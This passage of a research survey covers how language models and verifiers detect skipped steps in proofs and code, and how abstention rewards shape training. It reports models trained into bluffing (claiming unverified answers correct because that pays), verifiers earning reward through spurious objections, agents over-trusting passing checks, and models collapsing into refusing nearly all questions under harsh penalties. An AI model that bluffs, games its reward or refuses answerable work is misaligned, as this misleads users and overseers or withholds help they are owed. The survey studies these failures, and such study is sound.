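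Leniency therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model. VAIR solutions are in ordinary language and end in a number that the grader can work out independently. The formal proofs have no such number, and their rules require every line to follow from the lines it cites. These differences probably make models stricter with the proofs, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

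### A model's own errors

VAIR tests how models grade solutions written by someone else. To flag a gap in its own derivation, a model has to find fault with text it has just written, and early studies suggested that models were bad at this. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found that models became less accurate when asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

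In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to determine whether models leave errors uncorrected because they don't know a step is wrong or because they know but fail to act on it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. One model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 and explained addition at length when a user wrote it, but stopped without correcting it when the claim appeared in its own reply.

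Tsui calls this difference a *blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's rate of right answers falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that had not been trained to reason at length. For example, a model that reached the right answer 60% of the time with the user's error and 21.3% with its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.213/0.6, or 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models could often correct the error but didn't start to without the added word.

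The training data is a likely reason. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Newer models train on much more text of this kind, so the 64.5% figure is mainly of historical interest.

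Planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and showed them to the same models as a user's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author helps when the model has the knowledge to recognize the error, but it may often lack that knowledge for errors it makes itself.

#### Agents that can run tests

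Unlike those earlier models, modern agents can test their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten *terminal agents*, models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each agent attempted each of 89 tasks three times. In a fresh environment, the researchers replayed the commands from each attempt up to the first complete solution and ran the official tests. They then compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

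The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases without being explicitly told to. Their checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions. The second figure may overstate how often the agents noticed errors, because it counts any output that visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent at first overlooks it.

When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. When it showed none, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time, compared with about 32% for all first solutions. A reader could reasonably trust these agents when they report a problem, but much less when they report that everything passed.

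Stronger agents were not better at exposing their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the weaker Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed 69.75%. But only 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's first solutions were right, compared with 49% of GPT-5.5's, so many of Qwen3.5-9B's errors were probably easier to find.

The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors that their checks exposed. A flag would be most useful for the other half, where there was evidence of a specific problem that the agent failed to fix. Luo and colleagues measured whether the final solution worked, but not whether the agent told the user about the remaining problem.

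#### Whether the author matters

Luo and colleagues tested each agent only on its own work, so we can't tell from their results whether the agents would have done better on someone else's. A fair comparison has to account for some models making errors that are harder to find. In *Hard2Verify*, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may be due to subtle errors rather than favouritism.

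*Verification Mirage* (2026) examines how six verifiers judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the paper adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how readily other models accepted each model's errors. The cause might be shared blind spots or a familiar style of answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias towards wrong solutions from the verifier's own model family. Strong reasoning models gained most from checks by a different family, and the gains were larger when the verifier's own solutions were less similar to the ones it was checking.

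A fresh conversation doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model and had models review them. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, the Claude model got 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the text, which was not a statistically significant difference. Together, one new-session review by the Claude model and one review by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two new-session reviews by the Claude model found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer. The study is small, and Song had to exclude one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

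#### One step at a time

The most encouraging result is Arkoudas and Batzoglou's finding that models reject their own faulty steps when shown them alone. Nine leading models rejected all 928 steps tested, each from a different proof, and gave correct counterexamples. In one case, GPT-5.2 had derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like concluding that it is raining because it is either snowing or raining. When asked about that inference alone, it immediately identified the mistake.

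This is very different from the 4.3% to 10.8% that Tsui's models caught. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested newer models on simpler errors, but they also showed the models less text. Their models saw only the premises and conclusion of a single step, while Tsui's saw the error as part of a user's answer. Isolating a step may therefore matter more than changing its apparent author. It might also help models notice deleted steps. A model asked whether "25 miles between the stops" follows from "40 miles remain" would presumably say no, although Sun and colleagues did not test this.

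In practice, nobody knows beforehand which step is faulty, so a model would have to check all of them, and false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of sound 100-step proofs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Informal derivations are even harder to check, because a step often depends on definitions and assumptions from several pages earlier, and the checker has to know which of them are relevant.

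## Verifier models that look for skipped steps

Developers can use a verifier's scores to choose between derivations, or as the reward when they train the model that writes them. In training, no one corrects the verifier's mistakes before they affect the reward, so the model gets the same reward for a gap the verifier misses as for a sound step, and it loses the reward for a sound derivation if the verifier raises a false alarm.

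### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained an early and influential one at OpenAI. They gave human labellers competition-style problems, the correct final answers, and solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The labellers marked a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise.

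For most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. This saves work, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives another reason to stop there: "correct" may have no clear meaning for a step after an error. The result was about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process reward model learned to predict these labels, and so to estimate the probability that each step is correct.

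Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step probabilities, and also tried ranking them by the lowest step probability. When the model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

Neither formula includes a term for a missing step. If a solution has five steps that each score 0.97, the product is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, and the minimum is 0.97. If the third step is removed and the other scores stay the same, the product rises to about 0.89 and the minimum doesn't change, so a worse solution gets an equal or better score. The product falls only if the score of the step after the gap drops below about 0.94. In the solution to Henry's bike trip that leaves out the subtraction of 15, the step after the gap correctly states that he rode 25 miles between the stops. To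 catch the gap, the model has to give a true statement a lower score because it doesn't follow from the lines above it.

Lightman and colleagues' data gave the model little practice at this, because they deliberately chose convincing solutions with wrong answers for labelling. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer.

Sun and colleagues tested three newer process reward models on the VAIR solutions, which reach right answers through damaged reasoning. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rejected a solution if any step scored below 0.5. It rejected 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers and 91% of the circular ones, but only 49% of those with a deleted step. It also wrongly rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. A stricter threshold would probably not have helped much, because the lowest step score averaged above 0.8 both on the damaged solutions the model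 accepted and on sound solutions.

Sun and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. The model may give too little weight to earlier steps when it scores the current one, or the problem may come from how developers now produce labels. Human labels are expensive, so developers often use *Monte Carlo estimation* instead. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer. Nearly every attempt that starts from "25 miles between the stops" will end at 25, so the line after the gap gets a label close to 1. A strong model can reach the right answer despite almost any gap, so these labels may get worse at exposing gaps as the models that produce them improve.

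*ScalePRM* (2025) builds step labels by having a model verify the same solution repeatedly, so it needs neither human labels nor known answers. This avoids the problem with Monte Carlo labels, but a step with a gap that the model consistently misses will still be labeled as good.

### A verifier that has to give reasons

Shao and colleagues trained a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 that writes a report on each proof. In a report, the verifier can point out a missing step, which a list of step scores has no place for. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (details missing) or 0 (fatally flawed).

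The rubric also requires a proof to prove any result it cites from a paper. This stops a model from covering a gap with an invented source. Almost any research paper would fail this requirement, so it suits contests better than research.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians gave the proof a score of s, the verifier's reward is

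1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its report follows the required format. For a proof with a critical gap, s is 0, so the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and nothing for a score of 1.

The reward formula doesn't depend on what the verifier wrote about the faults. Suppose the verifier reads the flawed proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k+1, and objects that N might be even. This objection is wrong, because N is one more than a multiple of 4 and so is always odd. But if the verifier gives the proof a 0, it earns the full reward, just as it would for pointing out the real fault, that a number of the form 4k+1 may have no prime factors of that form, as in 21 = 3 · 7. The score is the verifier's final answer, so a reward that checks only the score has the same weakness as one that checks only a solver's final answer.

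Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the faults in a report are real and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports to provide the meta-verifier's training data. A report gets 1 if all the faults it describes are real, it describes the proof accurately, and its score matches the faults. It gets 0 if all the faults are spurious, and 0.5 otherwise. The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so a report whose only objection is that N might be even now gets no reward.

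The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had been trained against it, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

The meta-verifier also catches only false alarms. Under its instructions, a report of no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. A missed gap lowers the verifier's reward only when it makes the score wrong. If a proof has two critical gaps, a report that describes one of them and gives a score of 0 can earn the full reward. This trains a verifier to find enough gaps to justify its score, but a reader needs all of them flagged.

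### Labels without human graders

As the model that writes the proofs improves, its errors get subtler and people take longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each report that describes a fault m times. The report stands if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. If at least k of the reports that give the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
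4. If no report of a fault stands, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any other case, the proof goes to a human expert or out of the data.

Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and three reports give a proof a score of 0 while five give it a 1. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the label is 0, even though most of the reports found nothing wrong. If it confirms only one, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

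This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. It relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find. A label of 1 can't be confirmed in the same way, because it means only that no reported fault held up. If all n reports miss a gap, the proof enters the training data as complete, and the next verifier is rewarded for missing the gap too.

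### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

On its hardest problems, Shao and colleagues' finished system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the attempts ran out. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of rule on its own. Its method, *pessimistic verification*, rejects a proof if any one of several checks finds a fault.

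Suppose each check catches a faulty proof with probability q and wrongly rejects a sound one with probability f, and that the checks are independent. After n checks, the chance of missing the fault is (1 − q)ⁿ and the chance of rejecting a sound proof is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With q = 0.3 and f = 0.05:

| Checks | Faulty proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 8 | 6% | 34% |
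| 64 | almost none | 96% |

A majority vote would do much worse here than a single check, because at least five of the eight checks would have to find the fault, which happens only about 6% of the time. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments, where majority voting made almost no difference while pessimistic verification kept improving as they added checks.

The table also shows why the false alarm rate, f, matters. For at least half of sound proofs to pass all 64 independent checks, f would have to be about 1% or less.

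#### Checks that share blind spots

In practice the checks are correlated, because they usually come from the same model reading the same text. An average q of 0.3 could mean that the model has a 30% chance of catching each fault, or that it has a 60% chance for half of the faults and no chance for the rest. In the second case, eight checks still miss about 50% of the faults, instead of the 6% expected if the checks were independent, and adding more checks would barely help. False alarms can cluster in the same way. If the model always objects to the same 5% of sound proofs, eight checks reject 5% of them rather than 34%.

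In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for university-level proofs and tested it on 94 unseen proofs. Without a rule that a proof must pass all eight checks, the verifier rejected 77.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of the sound ones. If the eight checks had been independent, the rule would have caught practically every flawed proof but accepted only about 19% of the sound ones. Instead, it raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs to 85.0% and lowered the acceptance rate for sound ones to 79.4%. The checks mostly repeated each other, which spared the sound proofs but let about one flawed proof in seven pass all eight.

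Making the checks differ should help. Huang and colleagues' best method has the model check the whole proof, then focus on each half, then on each quarter, and stops at the first fault it finds. With at most seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini caught about 84% of the flawed olympiad proofs, up from about 68% with one check, but it accepted only 86% of the sound ones, down from 92%.

Some of those lost sound proofs were not sound. Huang and colleagues reviewed samples of the "wrongful" rejections by hand and sorted the objections:

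| Verifier | Critical error or hard-to-fill skip | Minor, fixable error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, over half of the supposed false alarms pointed to serious faults that the human graders had missed. The researchers were judging their own method, and the samples are small, but the difference between those models and Qwen3-30B-A3B is large. A developer who uses human grades to count a strong verifier's false alarms will probably count too many, and may then train the verifier to ignore real gaps.

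### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues also built a test for verifiers from 888 model-written proofs, at levels from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Their experts kept reading after the first error, unlike Lightman and colleagues' labellers, because the first error in a proof is often harmless and the fatal one comes later. The experts recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable ones. A second model then compared each verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis, and its judgements matched human assessments of the same explanations 96.7% of the time.

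| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

In about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections, the explanation didn't match the experts' analysis well enough. A reader who checked the step cited in the explanation might find nothing wrong there and conclude that the proof was fine.

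GPT-5.5 was also both too strict and too lenient. It rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them for things like conventional omissions, unusual notation or equivalent formulations. It accepted 112 flawed proofs, two thirds of which contained what Kong and colleagues class as reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims. Another 22% had structural faults, such as stopping before the argument was complete. Making the model stricter or more lenient overall would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Reducing both requires the model to better distinguish omissions that a reader can fill from steps that nobody has worked out.

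Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more of the flawed proofs they checked. On 31 problems that appeared in both of Kong and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between the two abilities across eleven models was 0.78. But proof-writing ability correlated only weakly (0.21) with a combined score that also counts sound proofs accepted, partly because some strong provers were so strict that they rejected sound proofs too.

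Training can change this balance. When Kong and colleagues rewarded their verifier only for correct verdicts, it rejected 67.3% of the flawed proofs in the held-out set. Rewarding its explanations as well raised this to 72.1%, and the verifier still accepted about as many sound proofs. When DeepSeek rewarded explanations, its verifier's scores did not become more accurate. The results may differ because Kong and colleagues' reward compares each explanation with an expert's full analysis, so a verifier loses reward for missing faults as well as for inventing them. This comparison requires expert analyses, and they collected about 2,000.

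Adding more of these expert-analysed proofs, most of them flawed, made the verifier too strict. It rejected 79.8% of flawed proofs but accepted only 56.8% of sound ones. Kong and colleagues then had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added the repaired versions as sound examples. Acceptance of sound proofs recovered to 81.4%, while rejection of flawed ones fell only to 77.0%. A verifier's false alarm rate can therefore depend heavily on how many sound proofs are in its training data.

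### Grading without a model solution

Contest graders usually have a reference solution and a marking scheme, but someone checking a new derivation has neither. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how much these aids matter. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that should lower the score by a particular number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

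The main measure was *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model's agreement with the experts was below 0.70 when it was given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them.

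When the models had the marking scheme, taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement by about 5% over a single grade. Ospanov and colleagues had set the models to give nearly the same output each time, so taking the most common grade had little chance of correcting an error.

Several models also graded too generously. Even with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave on average 1.35 points too many out of 7, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. Gemini's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it first argued for each possible grade and then repeatedly judged which argument was fairest. This procedure depends on the reference solution, so it can't help with a proof of something new. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little, but the drop to 0.53 is a reason for caution about using model graders on research.

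### Marking a step as open

Most verifiers have to call a proof right or wrong. If a verifier can't fill a gap but can't show that the step is false either, both answers claim more than it knows. Yifeng Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, therefore gives an agent a third option for each step. (This is not the Sun of the VAIR study.)

Every step starts as "open". The agent tries to write it out in full, and lists separately what it takes from the proof itself, what it takes from the literature and what is routine. It may mark the step "verified" only if the expanded argument works and every outside result has either a proof or a precise source that applies. It may mark the step "flawed" only if it can point to a definite error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. It must then recheck that objection, and it returns the step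 to "open" if the objection fails. A step that is too hard to resolve stays "open".

The agent's instructions also forbid it from verifying a step by substituting a different argument. This rule addresses a failure in the VAIR tests, where GPT-6 Astra solved an equation itself and gave the student credit. Routine omissions can still pass. To expand "25 miles between the stops", the agent would have to write down the missing subtraction, which it could list as routine. If the gap required a lemma, the agent would have to find support for the lemma or leave the step open.

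The agent accepts a proof once every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five attempts in a row make no progress on the open steps.

Sun tested the agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, on 21 solutions to the first batch of First Proof problems. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones, so it got 18 right. GPT-5.4 with an ordinary grading prompt averaged 16. A simpler agent also got 18 right, accepting 9 valid proofs and rejecting 9 invalid ones. It too worked through the proof in small steps and could leave them open, but it did not have to list and source what it used. That requirement seems to have led the first agent to reject one more invalid proof and one more valid one, which is too small a difference to show that it helps.

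The proofs were also public. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but the model may have seen discussions of the problems during training. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked simply to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects it had seen the material.

#### Two proofs about Lie groups

The invalid proof that only the strict agent caught and one of the valid proofs that it rejected address the same question. The question is whether a uniform lattice in a semisimple Lie group (a kind of discrete group inside a continuous group of symmetries) can be the fundamental group of a certain kind of closed manifold if the lattice contains an element of order 2. Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research, wrote both proofs.

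The invalid proof, 7A, derives a contradiction from the rule that a two-sheeted cover has twice the compactly supported Euler characteristic of the space it covers. The rule holds for finite complexes, but the proof applies it to an infinite one, where it can fail. Every run with the ordinary prompts or the simpler agent accepted the proof.

Sun then gave the strict agent a shortened version of 7A ten times, and the agent rejected it nine times. It called the step flawed because the claim contradicted earlier statements, but that is a poor reason, since the step is part of a proof by contradiction, where such a conflict is expected.

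The valid proof, 7B, failed because it didn't state that the groups in question are *linear*, meaning that their elements can be written as matrices. Specialists in this area assume this, but semisimple Lie groups in general don't have to be linear. The agent noticed that the proof needed the assumption, could not find it in the text, and refused to add it. Sun later supplied the assumption along with a sketch of the reference solution, and the agent verified the whole proof after raising and withdrawing two false objections. Sun attributes the original failure to the missing assumption, although the sketch may also have helped the agent verify the proof.

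The agent's other two wrongful rejections had a similar cause. In both proofs, a step divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's stated conditions allow them to be zero, but people who work with such matrices assume the entries are positive.

The verdict "rejected" is wrong for 7B, but the flag "this step is open because it needs the group to be linear" is accurate, and a specialist could settle it in a few seconds. A reader from outside the field would learn from it about an assumption the proof depends on. Sun's system rejects the whole proof if any step stays open, so a developer who used its verdict as a reward would penalise a correct proof for following the conventions of its field. A training signal could instead treat an open step as a request for the missing assumption, and withhold the reward only if the model can't supply it.

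## How rewards for saying "I don't know" produce honesty, bluffing or needless refusal

A verifier looks for gaps after a model has covered them. Developers can also change what the model earns for admitting that it is stuck. In the simplest scheme, a right answer pays 1, "I don't know" pays 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

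p − (1 − p)λ

This is more than 0 exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, as with the full penalty in First Proof's third batch, answering is worthwhile when the answer is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 9, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

Under a final-answer reward, λ is 0, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. In GRPO, "I don't know" then gets the lowest reward in its group and can never have a positive advantage. In the earlier example with 4 right answers out of 16, "I don't know" would get an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer.

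Chow published the threshold in 1970, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, for recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models, and argue that models make things up because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They prove that if graders give only 1 or 0, and always 0 for an abstention, then abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of earning 1.

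Most public tests work this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed popular leaderboards and found only one evaluation that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that a random guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 on average, while declining earns 0. He also cites an index with λ set at 1, where only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. The models below zero gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

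### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

A penalty for wrong answers requires a grader that can recognise them. Often a grader can confirm a model's claim that there is an error, but not a claim that there is none. A single failing test shows that a program has a bug, but passing tests don't show that it has none. Similarly, 21 = 3 · 7 is enough to refute the false 4k+1 step, but confirming that a proof has no gap requires checking every line.

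Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied training in this situation. In their coding task, the model sees a short Python function and a description of what it should do. Half of the functions are correct, and half contain one deliberate change. For example, a function for the nth term of an arithmetic progression might compute a + (n − 2)d instead of a + (n − 1)d. The model can answer CORRECT without giving a reason, or BUGGY with an input on which the function fails. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the correct function returns 9 and the altered one returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample.

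The reward is b for answering CORRECT on any program, r for answering BUGGY with a counterexample that an automatic check confirms, and 0 otherwise. Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that would have exposed every altered program, but they deliberately left them out of the reward so that each altered program would represent one whose bug the tests miss.

On an altered program, CORRECT is a *bluff*, an unsupported claim that the model makes because it pays more than an honest one. It always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the counterexample works. If p is the probability of that, the attempt is worth pr on average, so honesty should pay when

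pr/b > 1

GRPO pushes the model in the direction this comparison predicts. Suppose a group of n answers to an altered program contains k bluffs and n − k attempts. In the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov used, the expected advantages are

bluff: ((n − k)/n)(b − pr)  attempt: (k/n)(pr − b)

These always have opposite signs. With b = 0.3, r = 0.388 and p = 0.735, an attempt is worth 0.285, slightly less than a bluff, so every mixed group favours bluffing. Raising r to 0.51 makes an attempt worth 0.375, so every mixed group favours attempting instead. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, moves the threshold.

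Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions: two coding models, four versions of a logic task, and an abstention task. The logic task asks whether a goal follows from given facts by given rules. The model receives reward b for claiming that the goal follows without giving a valid proof, which is very close to rewarding a covered gap. A run *collapsed* if the model ended up giving the honest response on at most 20% of the problems where it could bluff, and *survived* if it did so on at least 60%. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Most runs with pr/b well below 1 collapsed, but some with pr/b just below 1 recovered.

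### Why a real check matters

In all the runs that recovered on the logic task, the reward depended on a real check. For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov used a "lottery" that gave an honest verdict a reward of r at random, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The probability of a reward equaled the model's success rate before training. At the start, the lottery and the checker give the same average reward, but only the checker gives more as the model's attempts improve.

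When pr/b started at 0.95 on the easier logic task, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, in one case to 6%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the share of valid attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted pr/b above 1 while the model was still making enough attempts to learn from. The "race" in the paper's title refers to this need to improve before attempts become too rare. At a starting value of 0.93, one of two runs with the checker ended honest, and at 0.80 none did.

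Training can also improve a model's honest attempts before unproved claims are rewarded. On the harder logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with no reward for unproved claims, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then began rewarding such claims, at a level that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92. The model with the earlier training ended 78–82% honest in three runs, while the original ended 20–47% honest.

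If a verifier used to reward flags confirms them unreliably, the reward is partly random, and the model gains less from learning to flag the right steps.

### The early dip and the harm from paying too much

The simple rule leaves out the programs that really are correct. Training teaches the model to answer CORRECT on those, and since every update changes the whole model, it becomes more likely to answer CORRECT on altered programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore derive a fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty:

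p̃r/b > 1 + κ,  where κ = s · (Wₒc)/(Wₜb)

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both answers. Wₒ is the sum of h(1 − h) over the correct programs, where h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a program, and Wₜ is the same sum over the altered programs. A program on which the model always gives the same answer adds nothing to either sum. On correct programs, the right answer earns c more than the wrong one. The quantity s measures how strongly an update on a correct program shifts the model's answer on an altered one, compared with an update on another altered program.

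At first κ is large, and it shrinks as the model settles on the correct programs. A run with pr/b slightly above 1 can therefore get worse before it improves. With pr/b at 1.25, the share of altered programs that one coding model caught fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have wrongly concluded that the reward taught only bluffing.

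When Bottman and Oblomkov trained this model on altered programs alone, the dip disappeared. But by step 30 the model no longer called any correct program correct.

Rewarding the answer BUGGY too heavily has a similar effect, because the model also becomes more likely to give that answer for correct programs. The table shows both coding models before and after training.

| pr/b | Qwen coder: altered programs caught | Qwen coder: correct programs accepted | Phi-3.5: altered programs caught | Phi-3.5: correct programs accepted |
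|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov's measure of honesty counts only altered programs, so a model that called everything buggy would get a perfect score. At a ratio of 2, the Qwen coder caught somewhat more bugs than before training, with about as many false alarms, and Phi-3.5 hardly changed. Only a narrow range of rewards avoided teaching either bluffing or false alarms.

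A model that has collapsed into bluffing can still represent internally whether a problem's goal follows from the facts. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model's activations before reinforcement learning on the easier logic task, and kept the probe unchanged afterwards. In ten collapsed models, a problem whose goal followed from the facts still scored higher than one whose goal didn't 92–99% of the time. However, the scores had shifted, so the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55–98% of the problems whose goals didn't follow. Anyone using the probe to catch bluffs would have needed a new cutoff.

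These models all had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most settings were run only once. The reward comparison doesn't depend on model size, so the effect probably has the same direction in larger models. The dip and the ceiling depend on how updates from one problem affect others, which could be quite different in a larger model.

### When the model refuses everything

When abstaining is rewarded, "I don't know" brings a guaranteed reward and answering becomes the risky attempt. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and makes an abstention worth λ, a right answer 1 + λ and a wrong answer 0. The rule pr/b > 1 then becomes p(1 + λ)/λ > 1, which is Chow's threshold again.

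Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems with this reward. Before training, 70.1% of the answers it gave were right, so answering and abstaining had the same average reward at λ = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. The model abstained on 2% of the test problems.

| Penalty λ | Multiple of 2.34 | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Abstentions after 100 steps |
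|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At λ = 2.93, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose above 75% within 40 steps. At λ = 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other before it stopped answering. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", GRPO provides no learning signal, so the model is unlikely to start answering again.

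The penalty changed how willing the model was to answer across the whole set more than it made the model decide problem by problem. Under the harshest penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which it would have kept answering if it had applied the threshold to each problem. With the two lightest penalties, it still answered most problems on which its success rate was so low that refusing would have earned more reward on average.

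Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, saw a similar switch on medical multiple-choice questions. They set the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward *a* for "I don't know". Answering then has the higher expected reward when the probability *p* of being right is greater than (1 + *a*)/2.

| Payment a | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Abstentions, 2B model (47% accurate before training) | Abstentions, 4B model (68% accurate before training) |
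|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The smaller model abstained much more often as the required chance of being right passed its accuracy, and the larger model did so as the required chance approached its accuracy. At a = 0.3, the larger model's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of the questions, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

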